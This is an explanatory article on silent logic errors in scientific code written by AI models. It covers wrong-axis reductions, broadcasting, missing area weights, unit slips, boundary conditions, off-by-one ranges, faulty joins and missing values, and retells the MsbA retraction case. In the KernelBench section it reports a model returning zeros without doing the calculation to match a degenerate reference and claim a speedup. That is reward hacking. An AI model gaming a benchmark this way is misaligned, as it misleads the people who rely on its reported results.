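# Silent logic errors in scientific code written by AI models: wrong axes and other mistakes that raise no error

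## What a silent logic error is, and why scientific code is prone to it

A silent logic error is a mistake in code that lets the program run to the end without raising an error but makes it return a wrong, plausible result. Scientific code is especially prone to these errors because scientists often run a program to compute a number that nobody knows yet, so they have nothing to check it against. Programmers have always made such errors, and AI language models, which now write much of the code that scientists use to analyse data and run simulations, make them too.

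### Three kinds of failure

Suppose a scientist has three temperature readings, `readings = [12, 14, 19]`, and wants their mean, which is 15. Each line of Python below is a failed attempt to compute it.

| Failure | Line of code | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax error | `mean = sum(readings / len(readings)` | A closing bracket is missing. Python rejects the program before running any of it. |
| Runtime crash | `mean = sum(readings) / len(reading)` | The name `reading` does not exist. Python stops at this line and prints an error message. |
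| Logic error | `mean = sum(readings[1:]) / len(readings[1:])` | The program finishes and returns 16.5. |

Python counts positions from 0, so `readings[1:]` means everything from the second reading onwards, and the last line averages only 14 and 19. Somebody used to R or MATLAB, which count from 1, could easily write this by mistake. But a scientist who wanted to drop the first reading, perhaps because the instrument was still warming up, would be right to write the same line. Whether the line is a mistake depends on the scientific intent, meaning the quantity the scientist wants computed, including any unwritten conventions. Python can't check the code against that intent, so it raises no error. The result, 16.5 degrees, is also a plausible mean temperature, so it gives the scientist no reason to recheck the code.

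### Arrays, axes and reductions

Much scientific data sits in arrays, which are grids of numbers with one or more dimensions. The table below holds temperatures from three weather stations over four days.

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Station A | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 |
| Station B | 20 | 21 | 23 | 24 |
| Station C | 3 | 6 | 5 | 2 |

In NumPy, the standard array library for Python, this becomes an array of shape (3, 4), with three rows and four columns. Each dimension is called an axis, and most code refers to an axis only by its position. Here axis 0 runs down the stations and axis 1 runs across the days.

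A reduction is an operation, such as a sum or a mean, that collapses one or more axes. For an array called `temps`, `temps.mean(axis=1)` averages over the days and returns one number per station (13, 22 and 4), while `temps.mean(axis=0)` averages over the stations and returns one number per day (11, 13, 14 and 14). The number in the brackets is the axis that disappears, which beginners often find backwards. If no axis is given, `temps.mean()` collapses both and returns 13, the mean of all twelve readings.

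The row and column headings are for the human reader. A plain NumPy array contains only the twelve numbers and their arrangement, so the programmer has to remember that axis 0 means stations, or put it in a comment. This is easy enough with two axes, but a climate data set may have four (time, altitude, latitude and longitude), and different research groups store them in different orders. Libraries also automatically stretch arrays of different shapes to fit each other, under a rule known as broadcasting.

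### The missing oracle

Finding a logic error by testing requires knowing the correct output. Software engineers call any source of that knowledge a test oracle. For a payroll program, the oracle might be an accountant with a calculator. Testers can recognize a crash as an error with almost no such knowledge, because programs are rarely meant to crash.

In *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982), the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker argued that testers often cannot tell correct output from incorrect, although testing theory at the time mostly assumed they could. She called a program non-testable if it has no oracle (a means of checking whether its output is correct) or if working out the correct answer by other means would take impractical effort. The plainest case is a program written to find an answer that nobody knows yet. Other programs produce too much output for anyone to check.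 Weyuker also considered testers who misunderstand what the program should do and so judge its output by the wrong standard.

Research code fits the first description closely, and often the second too. O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, make the same point about today's scientists, who often write code to explore data or simulate systems they cannot observe directly, and so do not know beforehand what a correct result looks like.

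Testing can still find faults in a non-testable program. Weyuker discussed the pseudo-oracle, a second program written independently for the same task. If the two programs disagree, at least one has a fault. A tester can also run the program on simplified inputs with known answers, though it may handle the easy cases correctly and fail on the hard ones. Otherwise, the tester can only check whether the output looks plausible, and a silent logic error produces plausible output by definition.

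### Two swapped columns and five retracted papers

The best-known example from before AI comes from structural biology. Geoffrey Chang, a protein crystallographer at the Scripps Research Institute, published a series of structures of transporter proteins, which carry molecules across cell membranes. The first, published in 2001, was of a bacterial protein called MsbA, and it attracted wide interest because some relatives of MsbA pump chemotherapy drugs out of cancer cells. In 2006 Chang discovered that a home-made data-analysis program had flipped two columns of data (Miller, 2006, *A Scientist's Nightmare*, *Science*).

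Crystallographers fire X-rays at a protein crystal and measure the intensity of the spots that the scattered rays produce. From these they compute a map of the electron density and fit a model of the protein into it. The calculation needs extra information that the spots alone do not supply, and one way to get it is to soak heavy atoms such as mercury into the crystal. The heavy atoms make certain paired spots differ slightly in strength. The useful quantity is the difference between the two,

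Δ = |F(h, k, l)| − |F(−h, −k, −l)|,

where h, k and l are the index numbers of a spot and |F| is an amplitude derived from its intensity. Chang's program converted intensities to amplitudes and put each member of the pair in the other's column. Every Δ kept its size and changed its sign. The notice in which Chang, Roth and colleagues (2006), in *Retraction*, withdrew three *Science* papers put it in one line, which the blog post *A Sign, a Flipped Structure, and a Scientific Flameout of Epic Proportions* (2007) quotes: the program had turned "(I+ and I-) to (F- and F+)".

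Reversing the sign of Δ would have produced nonsense if the data had fit only one arrangement of the heavy atoms, but they fit two equally well, one the mirror image of the other. Crystallographers normally try both and keep the one that gives a readable map. With the sign reversed, the wrong arrangement gave the readable map, which showed the protein's mirror image.

In *Analysis of errors in the structure determination of MsbA*, Jeffrey (2009) re-created the mistake on data from two other proteins by reversing the sign and running standard software. The statistics that crystallographers use to monitor this step were almost identical for the correct and the reversed data. At high resolution, a careful person would still have caught the error, because the map shows the protein's building blocks with the wrong handedness. Chang's first MsbA structure had a resolution of only 4.5 ångströms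 (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), which was too coarse to show this clearly.

One warning was a high free R factor, which measures how badly a model fits data held back from the fitting. Chang's group blamed disorder in the crystal and fitted sixteen copies of the model at once, which lowered the figure. In Jeffrey's judgement, the group put getting the number into a publishable range ahead of checking closely how the model fitted the map. Korkhov and Tate (2009) recount another warning in *An emerging consensus for the structure of EmrE*: the group's X-ray structures of a second transporter, EmrE, were completely different from one that researchers outside the lab had already obtained by electron microscopy. Christopher Higgins, a biochemist at Imperial College London, told Gawrylewski, in *Retractions unsettle structural bio*, that his group "knew it was wrong, but couldn't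 prove why".

Roger Dawson and Kaspar Locher in Switzerland provided the proof in September 2006, when they published the structure of a related transporter. Locher compared it on screen with one of Chang's structures and saw within minutes that Chang's was inverted. Chang then quickly traced the fault to the program, which his lab had inherited from another group. He told Gawrylewski that about ten lines of code caused the error and said of the program's output, "I didn't question it then". The source code was not available when Jeffrey looked into the case.

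By then the error had affected five papers over four years, and other publications had cited those papers 729 times. One biochemist was holding back several manuscripts based on the MsbA structure. Another, David Clarke of the University of Toronto, told Miller that journals had resisted his team's conflicting results, and that grant applications with preliminary findings that contradicted Chang's papers "were given a rough time".

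On a crystallography mailing list, Terwilliger, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, argued that other researchers could have found the problem if the group had deposited the paired measurements. Jeffrey recommended widely used, well-tested program suites over home-made conversions. Neither remedy would have made the faulty program print an error message. An independent result that people trusted exposed the fault, but it took five years to arrive.

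### When a model writes the code

Chang's lab had one small program that nobody questioned, but a lab that works with AI models can acquire many such programs in a week. *The Reciprocal Impact of Science and Software* (2026) reports a census of more than 180 million code repositories. By April 2026, AI agents (models that write and run code on their own) were making over 320,000 recorded changes a month in those repositories. In repositories for AI research and development, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that the amount of code regular contributors submitted rose by a median of 183% between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Over the same period, the rate of comments on AI-assisted changes fell to 36% of its starting level. Neither count is specific to the natural sciences, where good figures on volume are harder to find.

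There is better evidence on what scientists delegate. O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty analysed 527 written accounts of AI use that researchers gave in a 2025 survey. Data handling, visualisation, debugging, mathematical or scientific computing and statistical analysis made up 76% of the accounts that the team could classify by task. Much of this is work with arrays and reductions. *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (O'Brien, Parker and colleagues, 2025) describes the full survey, which reached 868 scientists who program, most of them at US universities. The best single predictor of how productive they felt with AI was how many lines of generated code they usually accepted at once, though it explained only about a tenth of the variation. Some respondents may have rewritten those lines afterwards, but large blocks of code are harder to read closely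 than small ones.

Many scientists also ask for code in languages and libraries they barely know. O'Brien (2025), in *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program*, interviewed 14 researchers at a US university and found that they used models instead of documentation to discover which functions an unfamiliar library offered. A researcher who receives a finished line of code without reading the function's manual page misses the chance to see which axis it collapses by default. In O'Brien's logs of real sessions, models several times introduced behaviour that the researcher had not intended and that could have affected the science, although the participants were mostly confident that they would catch errors.

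Generated code also tends to have sensible variable names and tidy comments, whether or not it computes the right thing. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) describes the errors of an AI agent working on simulation software as "syntactically valid, contextually plausible, and semantically wrong". In one case, the agent left a term out of an equation for the concentration of trapped atoms in a material. The published paper it was following had the same omission, so comparing the code with that paper would have made the code look correct. Human reviewers and extensive testing found the error, which automated checks alone did not catch.

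As models improve, a larger share of their remaining errors produce no error message. *Can LLMs Solve Science or Just Write Code?* (2026) tested models on writing solvers for quantum physics problems. The weaker models failed mainly by producing code that did not run or that misused a library. With more capable models, the main difficulty shifted from getting code to run to getting the science right.

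People who work on the problem disagree about the remedy. Some argue that code is correct only if it does what the scientist intended, so the scientist must state that intent in full before the model writes anything. Others expect better models to remove most of these errors without special measures. A third group would limit what models may write and have them call validated tools, which are analysis functions that experts have written and checked and the model cannot alter. A fourth would let the model write any code and test the results against known quantities, as Chang's structure was tested against Locher's.

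## Wrong axes and related mistakes, worked through in code

How well these remedies work depends on what causes the errors. Many errors in array code occur because a plain array does not record what its axes stand for, so an array library can check only whether the sizes fit. If they do, it runs the line and returns a result, even if a programmer or a model has picked the wrong axis. The examples below use NumPy, imported as `np`, and pandas, a Python library for labelled tables, imported as `pd`.

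### Averaging over the wrong axis

Suppose three weather stations each report for three days, and a scientist wants the mean temperature at each station.

```python
temps = np.array([[10, 12, 14],    # station A
                  [20, 22, 24],    # station B
                  [30, 32, 34]])   # station C

temps.mean(axis=1)   # [12, 22, 32]   one mean per station
temps.mean(axis=0)   # [20, 22, 24]   one mean per day
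```

The scientist needs `axis=1`. With `axis=0` the code returns the daily means, and there are three of those as well. If the next line attaches the station names, station B's mean is right by coincidence, but station A appears to average 20 degrees and station C 24, so they seem to differ by 4 degrees when they really differ by 20.

Comparing the overall mean does not reveal the wrong axis. The three station means average 22, and so do the three daily means. The two averages match for any complete table, because each reading counts equally whichever axis the code averages first. The spread of the means does change, but only someone who already knows roughly how much the stations differ would notice.

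A fourth day of data would make the mistake easier to catch, since `axis=0` would then return four numbers for three stations. `pd.Series(means, index=names)` would raise an error because the lengths differ. But `zip(names, means)`, another common way to attach the names, stops at the end of the shorter list and drops the fourth number without a message.

In calculations with many axes, programmers often give each axis a letter. For example, `np.einsum("sd->s", temps)` sums temperatures over days (d) for each station (s). NumPy raises an error if one letter stands for two axes of incompatible lengths, but it cannot detect a mix-up between axes of the same length. *LQCDMaster* (2026) describes an AI agent that writes code for simulating quarks. In this code, a quark has a spin axis of length 4 and a colour axis of length 3. The system's automatic checks caught mismatched letters and array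 shapes, and the agent corrected them. Several calculations for baryons (particles made of three quarks) passed the syntax checks and test runs but gave different numbers from expert-written code. *LQCDMaster* points to the complicated routing of spin and colour in these calculations. Swapping two spin axes would not cause an error because they have the same length, though confusing a spin axis with a colour axis normally would.

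*Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (Choi, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) introduced BugSourceBench, a collection of faulty programs for testing how well models repair code. One task is to run a principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions in which data vary most, on the "sum of rows" of a table. In the two versions that human annotators edited, the code sums along axis 1, which gives one total per row. The programs by two small models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and gpt-oss-20b, sum along the wrong axis, axis 0, which gives one total per column.

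The mistake arises partly because "the sum of the rows" can mean either the total of each row or all the rows added together, which is what axis 0 computes. The output also does little to reveal it. The task asks for a chart of the share of variance that the first component explains, and for a single column of numbers that share is always 100% unless the numbers are all equal, so both axes usually produce the same bar. One of the two model programs also laid the totals out as a single row, which leaves only one observation and makes the share undefined.

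We can't use BugSourceBench to estimate how often models choose the wrong axis, because it includes only incorrect programs. Choi and colleagues asked each model to solve the tasks in the ordinary way, drew up to 16 attempts per task, and kept one that ran without errors such as an undefined name but failed at least one test. Many of these programs are only partly wrong. Those by gpt-oss-20b failed 53.5% of their tests on average, so a scientist who tried one or two inputs could easily have seen correct output.

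### Dividing by the wrong totals

Biologists who study single cells count the RNA molecules from each gene in each cell. The equipment captures more molecules from some cells than from others for technical reasons, so they usually start by dividing each count by the total for its cell.

```python
counts = np.array([[ 10,  90],     # cell 1: gene 1, gene 2
                   [100, 900]])    # cell 2: gene 1, gene 2

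counts / counts.sum(axis=1, keepdims=True)   # [[0.10, 0.90], [0.10, 0.90]]
counts / counts.sum(axis=0, keepdims=True)   # [[0.09, 0.09], [0.91, 0.91]]
counts / counts.sum(axis=1)                  # [[0.10, 0.09], [1.00, 0.90]]
```

The first division is correct. In both cells, gene 1 accounts for 10% of the molecules and gene 2 for 90%, so the cells are identical, and the tenfold difference in the raw counts came from the equipment.

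The second line divides by the gene totals, 110 and 990. Cell 2 now appears ten times as active as cell 1 in both genes, which a biologist might mistake for a discovery. All the values lie between 0 and 1, as proportions should. The division works on a table of any shape, so this mistake never raises an error.

The third line uses the right axis but still gives wrong results. `counts.sum(axis=1)` collapses the gene axis and returns a flat array of two cell totals, [100, 1000]. NumPy matches a flat array to columns, so it divides the gene 1 column by the total for cell 1 and the gene 2 column by the total for cell 2. Adding `keepdims=True` to the sum keeps the collapsed axis with a length of 1, so NumPy divides each row by its own total.

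With two cells and three genes, the third line would stop with an error, because two totals cannot line up with three columns. It runs only if the table is square. Real single-cell data sets rarely have equal numbers of cells and genes, so a biologist would probably see the error at once. But square tables are normal in other fields, such as tables of distances between sites or of the probabilities of moving from one state to another. People also tend to make square tables when they write small examples to test their code.

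Summing each row separates the three results, because proportions within a cell should add up to 1. The rows add up to about 0.18 and 1.82 in the second result, and to 0.19 and 1.90 in the third.

KernelBench, a widely used benchmark, contains a related mistake. In each of its 250 tasks, a model writes a fast program for a graphics processor, and reference code defines the right answer. In one task, the reference code takes the maximum of each row, which leaves one number per row, and then subtracts the mean of each row from it. The mean of one number is that number, so the result is zero for every input. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) identifies this task and two others whose reference code always returns zero. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exploited this by returning zeros without doing the calculation, which matched the reference output and recorded a 34-fold speedup.

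### Broadcasting

NumPy lined up the cell totals with the columns because of its broadcasting rule. It compares the shapes of two arrays from the last axis backwards. Two lengths fit if they are equal or if one of them is 1, and a missing axis counts as length 1. NumPy then repeats the values along any axis of length 1 until the shapes match. This is usually convenient, and it is why `temps - 22` subtracts 22 from every reading.

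A question from the programming site Stack Overflow illustrates the rule. *DS-1000* (Lai, Li and colleagues, 2022), an early benchmark for data analysis code, includes it among its problems.

```python
m = np.array([[1, 2, 3], [4, 5, 6], [7, 8, 9]])
c = np.array([0, 1, 2])

m * c            # [[0, 2, 6], [0, 5, 12], [0, 8, 18]]   scales the columns
m * c[:, None]   # [[0, 0, 0], [4, 5, 6], [14, 16, 18]]  scales the rows
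```

The person who asked the question wanted to scale the columns. Someone who wanted to scale the rows and wrote `m * c` would scale the columns instead and get no error, because the table has three rows and three columns. Tests on inputs like this one can catch the mistake only by comparing values. Lai and colleagues compared values, but with an average of 1.6 test cases per problem.

Broadcasting does more damage when it creates an unintended axis. Some machine learning libraries return predictions as a table with one column, of shape (n, 1), while the measured values are in a flat list of shape (n,). Here is the usual calculation of the mean squared error for three exactly correct predictions.

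```python
y = np.array([1, 2, 3])           # measured values, shape (3,)
p = np.array([[1], [2], [3]])     # predictions, shape (3, 1)

np.mean((p - y) ** 2)             # 1.333...
np.mean((p.ravel() - y) ** 2)     # 0.0
```

In the first calculation, NumPy stretches both arrays to three by three and subtracts every measured value from every prediction:

| | y = 1 | y = 2 | y = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
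| p = 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| p = 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| p = 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Only the diagonal holds the differences the scientist wanted. The nine squared differences add up to 12, so their mean is 12/9, or 4/3. The second calculation flattens the predictions with `ravel()` first and gives the correct error of 0.

A short derivation gives the score for any data. Let the predictions be p₁ to pₙ with mean p̄, and the measured values y₁ to yₙ with mean ȳ. The faulty code computes

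M = (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ (pᵢ − yⱼ)².

Write each value as its mean plus a deviation, pᵢ = p̄ + aᵢ and yⱼ = ȳ + bⱼ. The deviations aᵢ add up to zero, and so do the bⱼ. Expanding the square gives

(pᵢ − yⱼ)² = aᵢ² + bⱼ² + (p̄ − ȳ)² − 2aᵢbⱼ + 2(p̄ − ȳ)(aᵢ − bⱼ).

Now average over all n² pairs. The aᵢ² terms average to the variance of the predictions, Var(p), and the bⱼ² terms to the variance of the measured values, Var(y), where both variances divide by n. The last term averages to zero because the deviations do. The aᵢbⱼ term also vanishes, because every aᵢ meets every bⱼ and the sum of all the products is (Σaᵢ)(Σbⱼ) = 0. This leaves

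M = Var(y) + Var(p) + (p̄ − ȳ)².

For the numbers 1, 2 and 3 the variance is 2/3, so a perfect prediction scores 2/3 + 2/3 + 0 = 4/3. The correct calculation averages only over matching pairs, where the products aᵢbᵢ do not cancel. It gives M − 2Cov(p, y), where the covariance Cov measures how far the predictions and measured values rise and fall together. The faulty score lacks this covariance term, the only one that depends on which prediction belongs to which measurement. A permutation test would reveal the error because shuffling the predictions leaves the faulty score unchanged.

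The faulty score is lowest when Var(p) and the difference between the means are both zero, so the best-scoring prediction is a constant equal to the mean of the data. Predicting 2 every time scores 2/3, half the score of the perfect prediction. If a model is trained to minimise this score, the score falls for a while and levels off at Var(y), and the model ends up giving the same answer for every input, just as it would if the data set had nothing to learn from.

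Whether this mistake triggers a message depends on details unrelated to the science. PyTorch, a machine learning library, prints a warning if its built-in error function receives arrays of different shapes, but a handwritten formula like the one above gives none. The code runs in an instant with a thousand predictions, but with 100,000 the unwanted table has ten billion entries and takes up about 80 gigabytes, so many computers would run out of memory and the program would crash.

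Broadcasting can also hide such errors from the tests meant to catch them. Many tests compare a result with the expected answer using `np.allclose`, which returns True if all the values agree within a small tolerance. According to NumPy's description of the function, reproduced in *symjax* (Balestriero, 2020), the two arrays "need not have the same shape". So `np.allclose(22, [22, 22, 22])` returns True, even though it compares a single number with a list. An empty array also passes a comparison with any single number, because NumPy broadcasts the number to length zero, leaving no values to compare. A test that compares the shapes first avoids both problems.

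### A wrong index that passed every test

Zhang and colleagues also found model-written code that matched an array to the rows instead of the columns and still passed every test. One KernelBench task asks for the mean hinge loss, which measures how badly predictions separate two classes labelled +1 and −1. The predictions form a table of 32,768 rows by 32,768 columns, with one label, called a target, for each column. Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, wrote a kernel (a small program that runs on a graphics processor) that looked up `targets[row]` instead of `targets[col]`.

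A two-by-two version in NumPy shows the effect.

```python
pred    = np.array([[0.9, 0.1],
                    [0.9, 0.1]])
targets = np.array([1, -1])

np.maximum(0, 1 - pred * targets).mean()            # 0.6   one target per column
np.maximum(0, 1 - pred * targets[:, None]).mean()   # 1.0   one target per row
```

The results differ because these predictions are high in the column with target +1 and low in the column with target −1. The benchmark's test data had no such pattern, because its predictions were random numbers between 0 and 1 and its targets were also random.

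On such data the two versions give nearly the same result. The loss for each entry is 1 minus the product of the prediction and the target. The predictions average 0.5, and the code uses each target 32,768 times whether it applies the targets along the rows or the columns, so the average prediction contributes the same amount to both sums. The results differ only because the predictions scatter randomly around 0.5, and averaging more than a billion entries shrinks that difference to about 0.00001. Zhang and colleagues allowed a difference of 0.001, and the kernel would almost certainly have passed even under KernelBench's original limit of 0.0001.

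So the kernel passed the standard test and counted as an 8.3-fold speedup. To catch shortcuts, Zhang and colleagues had also added three tests that multiplied the inputs by 3, 0.01 and −1. The kernel passed those as well, because rescaled random numbers are still random. The test with −1 could not have exposed it, because flipping the signs of both the predictions and the targets leaves their product unchanged.

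The added tests did catch other faults. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that computed a variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, a formula that loses precision when the two are large and close together. The kernel's error was below 0.0001 on the standard inputs but reached 0.236 on the tripled ones. Multiplying the inputs changes their size, which affects rounding, but not their arrangement. All four tests also used the same square shape, because GPU programmers legitimately tune a kernel to one shape and Zhang and colleagues did not want to penalise that.

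They found the wrong index only when they had two other models read the source code. They call it a "hack", meaning code that gets a good score without doing the task, but it could just as well be an accident, since a person could easily type `row` instead of `col`.

### The right axis with the wrong weights

Code can average over the intended axis and still compute the wrong mean. Most global climate data sit on a grid with equal steps of latitude and longitude. The cells get narrower towards the poles because the lines of longitude converge, so a cell's area is proportional to the cosine of its latitude. A cell at 60 degrees north has half the area of one at the equator, and an average over the Earth's surface has to give it half the weight.

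```python
lat   = np.array([0, 60])
temps = np.array([300, 270])                          # kelvin

temps.mean()                                          # 285
np.average(temps, weights=np.cos(np.deg2rad(lat)))    # 290
```

The weighted mean is (300 × 1 + 270 × 0.5)/1.5 = 290 K. The plain mean gives the cold cell too much influence and comes out 5 K lower. The Earth's average surface temperature is about 288 K, so neither number looks strange. The same error affects measurements of change over time. If the equator warms by 1 K and the cell at 60 degrees by 3 K, the plain mean gives 2 K of warming and the weighted mean about 1.7 K.

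`temps.mean()` gives every value equal weight, which works for weather stations, which have no area, but not for latitude-longitude grid cells, which get smaller toward the poles. NumPy raises no error because nothing in the array marks the values as grid cells. Naming the axes wouldn't help much, since the code correctly averages over latitude and only omits the area weights.

A test that gives every cell the same temperature also misses this mistake, because the weighted and unweighted means agree. A better test uses a pattern with a known average. For example, the square of the sine of the latitude averages 1/3 over the surface of a sphere but 1/2 over equal steps of latitude.

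The same thing happens whenever groups differ in size. If a treatment works for 20% of 10 patients at one hospital and 40% of 90 patients at another, the average of the two rates is 30%, but the treatment worked for 38% of all patients. The right figure depends on whether the scientist wants to know about hospitals or patients.

### Units

A number in an array carries no unit, so code can add metres to feet without raising an error. The weights above are open to the same kind of mistake, because `np.cos` expects an angle in radians and the latitudes are in degrees. If the code leaves out the conversion with `np.deg2rad`, the mean of the two temperatures comes out at about 900 K, which is obviously wrong. But if the colder cell is at 45 degrees instead of 60, the same omission gives 289.7 K, which looks plausible even though the correct answer is 287.6 K.

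Models make unit errors in simulation scripts too. In *Evaluating LLM-generated code for domain-specific languages*, Holbrook, Verduzco and Strachan (2026) asked models to write scripts for LAMMPS, which simulates the motion of atoms. LAMMPS accepts lengths either in ordinary units or as multiples of the lattice spacing, the distance at which a crystal's pattern of atoms repeats. In one script for a niobium projectile hitting a target, Claude Sonnet 4.6 multiplied by the lattice spacing one extra time. This made the system 3.3 times too large in each direction, or about 36 times too large in volume.

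The script was valid and had passed an automatic syntax check and a short trial run, but it simulated a much bigger block of metal than intended. An expert found the error by reviewing the script. According to Holbrook and colleagues, only a human check, such as looking at a picture of the simulated system, could have found it. In other scripts, models set the lattice spacing itself to a default of 1 ångström, which is too small for any of the metals in the study.

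### Boundary conditions

A simulation of heat flow requires conditions at the edges of the object. For example, if one end of a metal rod is held at 100 degrees and the other at 0, the middle settles at 50 degrees. The excerpt below is from an input file for MOOSE, an open-source program for simulating heat, stress and other physical processes.

```
[BCs]
  [left]
    type = DirichletBC
    variable = T
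    boundary = left
    value = 100
  []
[]
```

The file fixes the left end at 100 degrees but sets no condition at the right end. MOOSE does not treat this as an error. In the method it uses, nothing flows through a boundary with no condition, so the right end behaves as if it were insulated and the whole rod settles at 100 degrees. The file would be correct for a rod that really is insulated at that end.

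In *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 220 simulation requests to each of three models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, and compared the resulting MOOSE files with files written by experts. Of the 348 files that ran, 180 described a different physical problem from the one requested. Of these, 83 had a wrong boundary condition and 104 had a wrong coefficient, such as a conductivity (some had both).

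Most of these differences changed the answer. Song and colleagues solved a subset of the problems, and 56 of the 63 faulty files they could compare gave answers more than 1% away from the expert's. The typical error was as large as the solution. They also built five examples with deliberate errors, all based on a substance spreading past a hole. One changes the edge of the hole so that it absorbs the substance instead of blocking it. The others drop a source, make the material uniform, leave out the change over time or start from the wrong initial state. All five run to the end and produce a smooth, believable picture.

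### Ranges that are off by one

Suppose a scientist wants the average yearly rainfall for 1991 to 2020, a standard 30-year period, and every year had 600 mm. Python's `range` leaves out its end point, so `range(1991, 2020)` stops at 2019 and covers only 29 years.

```python
sum(rain[year] for year in range(1991, 2020)) / 30    # 580, not 600
```

The answer is about 3% too low, well within the normal variation of rainfall. Python raises no error because 29 years is a valid range. This is harder to remember because pandas includes the end of a label range, so `rain.loc[1991:2020]` includes 2020. Thresholds cause similar trouble, since `age > 65` leaves out a patient who is exactly 65 and `age >= 65` does not. If the ends of a range are reversed, as in `range(2020, 1991)`, the range is empty, so the loop never runs and the total is 0.

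Models can also lose count when they work through code without running it. *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (2025) examined models that predicted the output of given programs step by step, and lists miscounted lengths as a common source of off-by-one errors. One model counted 96 items in a list of 50 a's and 50 b's. These models were reading code rather than writing it, but a model needs the same skill to check its own loop in its reasoning.

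### Duplicated and lost rows after a join

Scientists often combine two tables by matching a shared column, an operation called a join. Here an ecologist has the plant biomass of two plots and a list of visits to them.

```python
plots  = pd.DataFrame({"plot": ["A", "B"], "biomass": [10, 40]})
visits = pd.DataFrame({"plot": ["A", "B", "B", "B"],
                       "observer": ["Li", "Li", "Roy", "Kim"]})

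plots["biomass"].mean()                              # 25
plots.merge(visits, on="plot")["biomass"].mean()     # 32.5
```

Plot B had three visits, so its biomass appears three times in the joined table, which raises the mean from 25 to 32.5. pandas repeats the value by design, because some analyses need one row per visit. The duplicates also make the sample look larger than it is, which can make the result of a statistical test look more certain than it is. With `validate="one_to_one"`, pandas raises an error if a value in the matching column occurs more than once in either table.

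*LongDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for long data analysis sessions, lists several mistakes of this type among its categories of coding error. An agent that has understood the task may still join the correct tables on the wrong column or with the wrong type of join, group rows by the wrong columns, or keep the wrong row when it removes duplicates.

A join can also lose rows. *DataSage* (2025) describes an AI agent called AgentPoirot that tried to measure the effect of a marketing campaign on sales. The dates were text in one table and date objects in the other, so the join returned no rows. The agent then concluded that the campaign had no impact. Recent versions of pandas raise an error for many joins between text and dates, but if both columns store dates as text in different formats, such as "2023-07-01" and "01/07/2023", the join still returns an empty table.

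### Missing values

When an instrument fails, some older data formats fill the gap with an impossible number such as −999. If code includes that number in a mean, the error is easy to spot in a short list, because a single −999 among four temperatures pulls the mean far below zero. But in a record of 10,000 hourly readings with a true mean of 15 degrees, one −999 lowers the mean by only 0.1 degrees.

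Most Python code marks gaps with NaN, short for "not a number", and different functions treat it differently.

```python
np.mean([14, np.nan, 16])                           # nan
pd.Series([14, np.nan, 16]).mean()                  # 15.0
pd.Series([np.nan, np.nan]).sum()                   # 0.0
(np.array([31, 32, np.nan, np.nan]) > 30).mean()    # 0.5
```

NumPy's mean returns NaN, which at least alerts the scientist. The mean in pandas skips the gap, which is often what people want. But the sum in pandas returns 0 for a gauge that was broken for the whole period, so a faulty instrument looks like a drought. The last line is meant to calculate the share of days above 30 degrees. Because `NaN > 30` is False, the two missing days count as cool and the answer is 50%, although both of the recorded days were hot. The opposite error can happen with `np.all`, which checks whether every value in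 an array is true and counts NaN as true, according to the NumPy notes that Balestriero reproduces.

### Traces and checks

Most of these errors leave some trace in the final or intermediate output, but a scientist has to know where to look. The table lists each error's trace and a check that could expose it.

| Error | Trace it leaves | Check that could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the wrong axis | The result has the length of the wrong axis, which shows only if the lengths differ. The overall mean is unchanged. | Run the code on a table with unequal sides, and work out one row by hand. |
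| Division by the wrong totals | The proportions within each cell do not add up to 1. | Add up the result along the intended axis. |
| Row totals without the kept dimension | An error if the table is not square, and wrong row sums if it is. | Run the code on a table that is not square. |
| Unwanted broadcasting | An n by n table in the middle of the calculation. | Compare shapes before subtracting, and score a perfect prediction, which should give 0. |
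| Row index in place of column index | Almost none in an average over random, square data. | Use predictions with a clear pattern across the columns. |
| Missing area weights | The mean leans towards the values near the poles. | Average a pattern whose true mean is known and that varies with latitude. |
| Wrong unit | Values or sizes are often off by a recognisable factor, such as 3.3. | Convert one known value by hand, and plot the simulated system. |
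| Missing boundary condition | The solution flattens out towards the edge. | Solve a simple case by hand, such as the rod. |
| Range off by one | One item is missing or extra. | Print the first item, the last item and the number of items. |
| Duplicated or lost rows after a join | The number of rows changes. | Count the rows before and after the join. |
| Mishandled missing values | Fewer valid values than expected, or an impossible minimum such as −999. | Count the gaps and look at the smallest and largest values. |

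## The view that only the scientist's intent can settle correctness

Many of these checks work only for someone who already knows what the code should compute. A biologist who wants proportions within each cell can catch a wrong division by checking whether each row adds up to 1. But if the biologist wants to know how each gene's molecules are spread across the cells, the columns should each add up to 1 instead. Supporters of the first view therefore want scientists to state their intent in advance.

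*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) argues that, for software in general, reliable AI-written code depends less on better code generation than on turning what users want into specifications that a computer can check. For example, a request to remove duplicates from the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives [1, 2, 3, 4], or dropping every number that appears more than once, which gives [1, 3, 4].

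### The argument in steps

1. The same line of code, such as `readings[1:]`, can be right for one question and wrong for another.
2. A request in ordinary language, such as "the sum of rows", often fits several quantities, and the data allow all of them.
3. Suppose two scientists send a model the same request and the same data but want different quantities, and both receive the same code. If the code computes what one of them wanted, it is wrong for the other.
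4. A procedure that reads only the request, the data and the code has identical input in both cases, so it has no basis for giving different verdicts.
5. Therefore no such procedure can always tell whether the code is right. It needs to know what the scientist meant, and only the scientist can supply that.

Steps 1 to 4 hold no matter how capable the procedure is. They also go further than Weyuker's point that nobody may know the correct output, because here only the scientist knows which question the output should answer.

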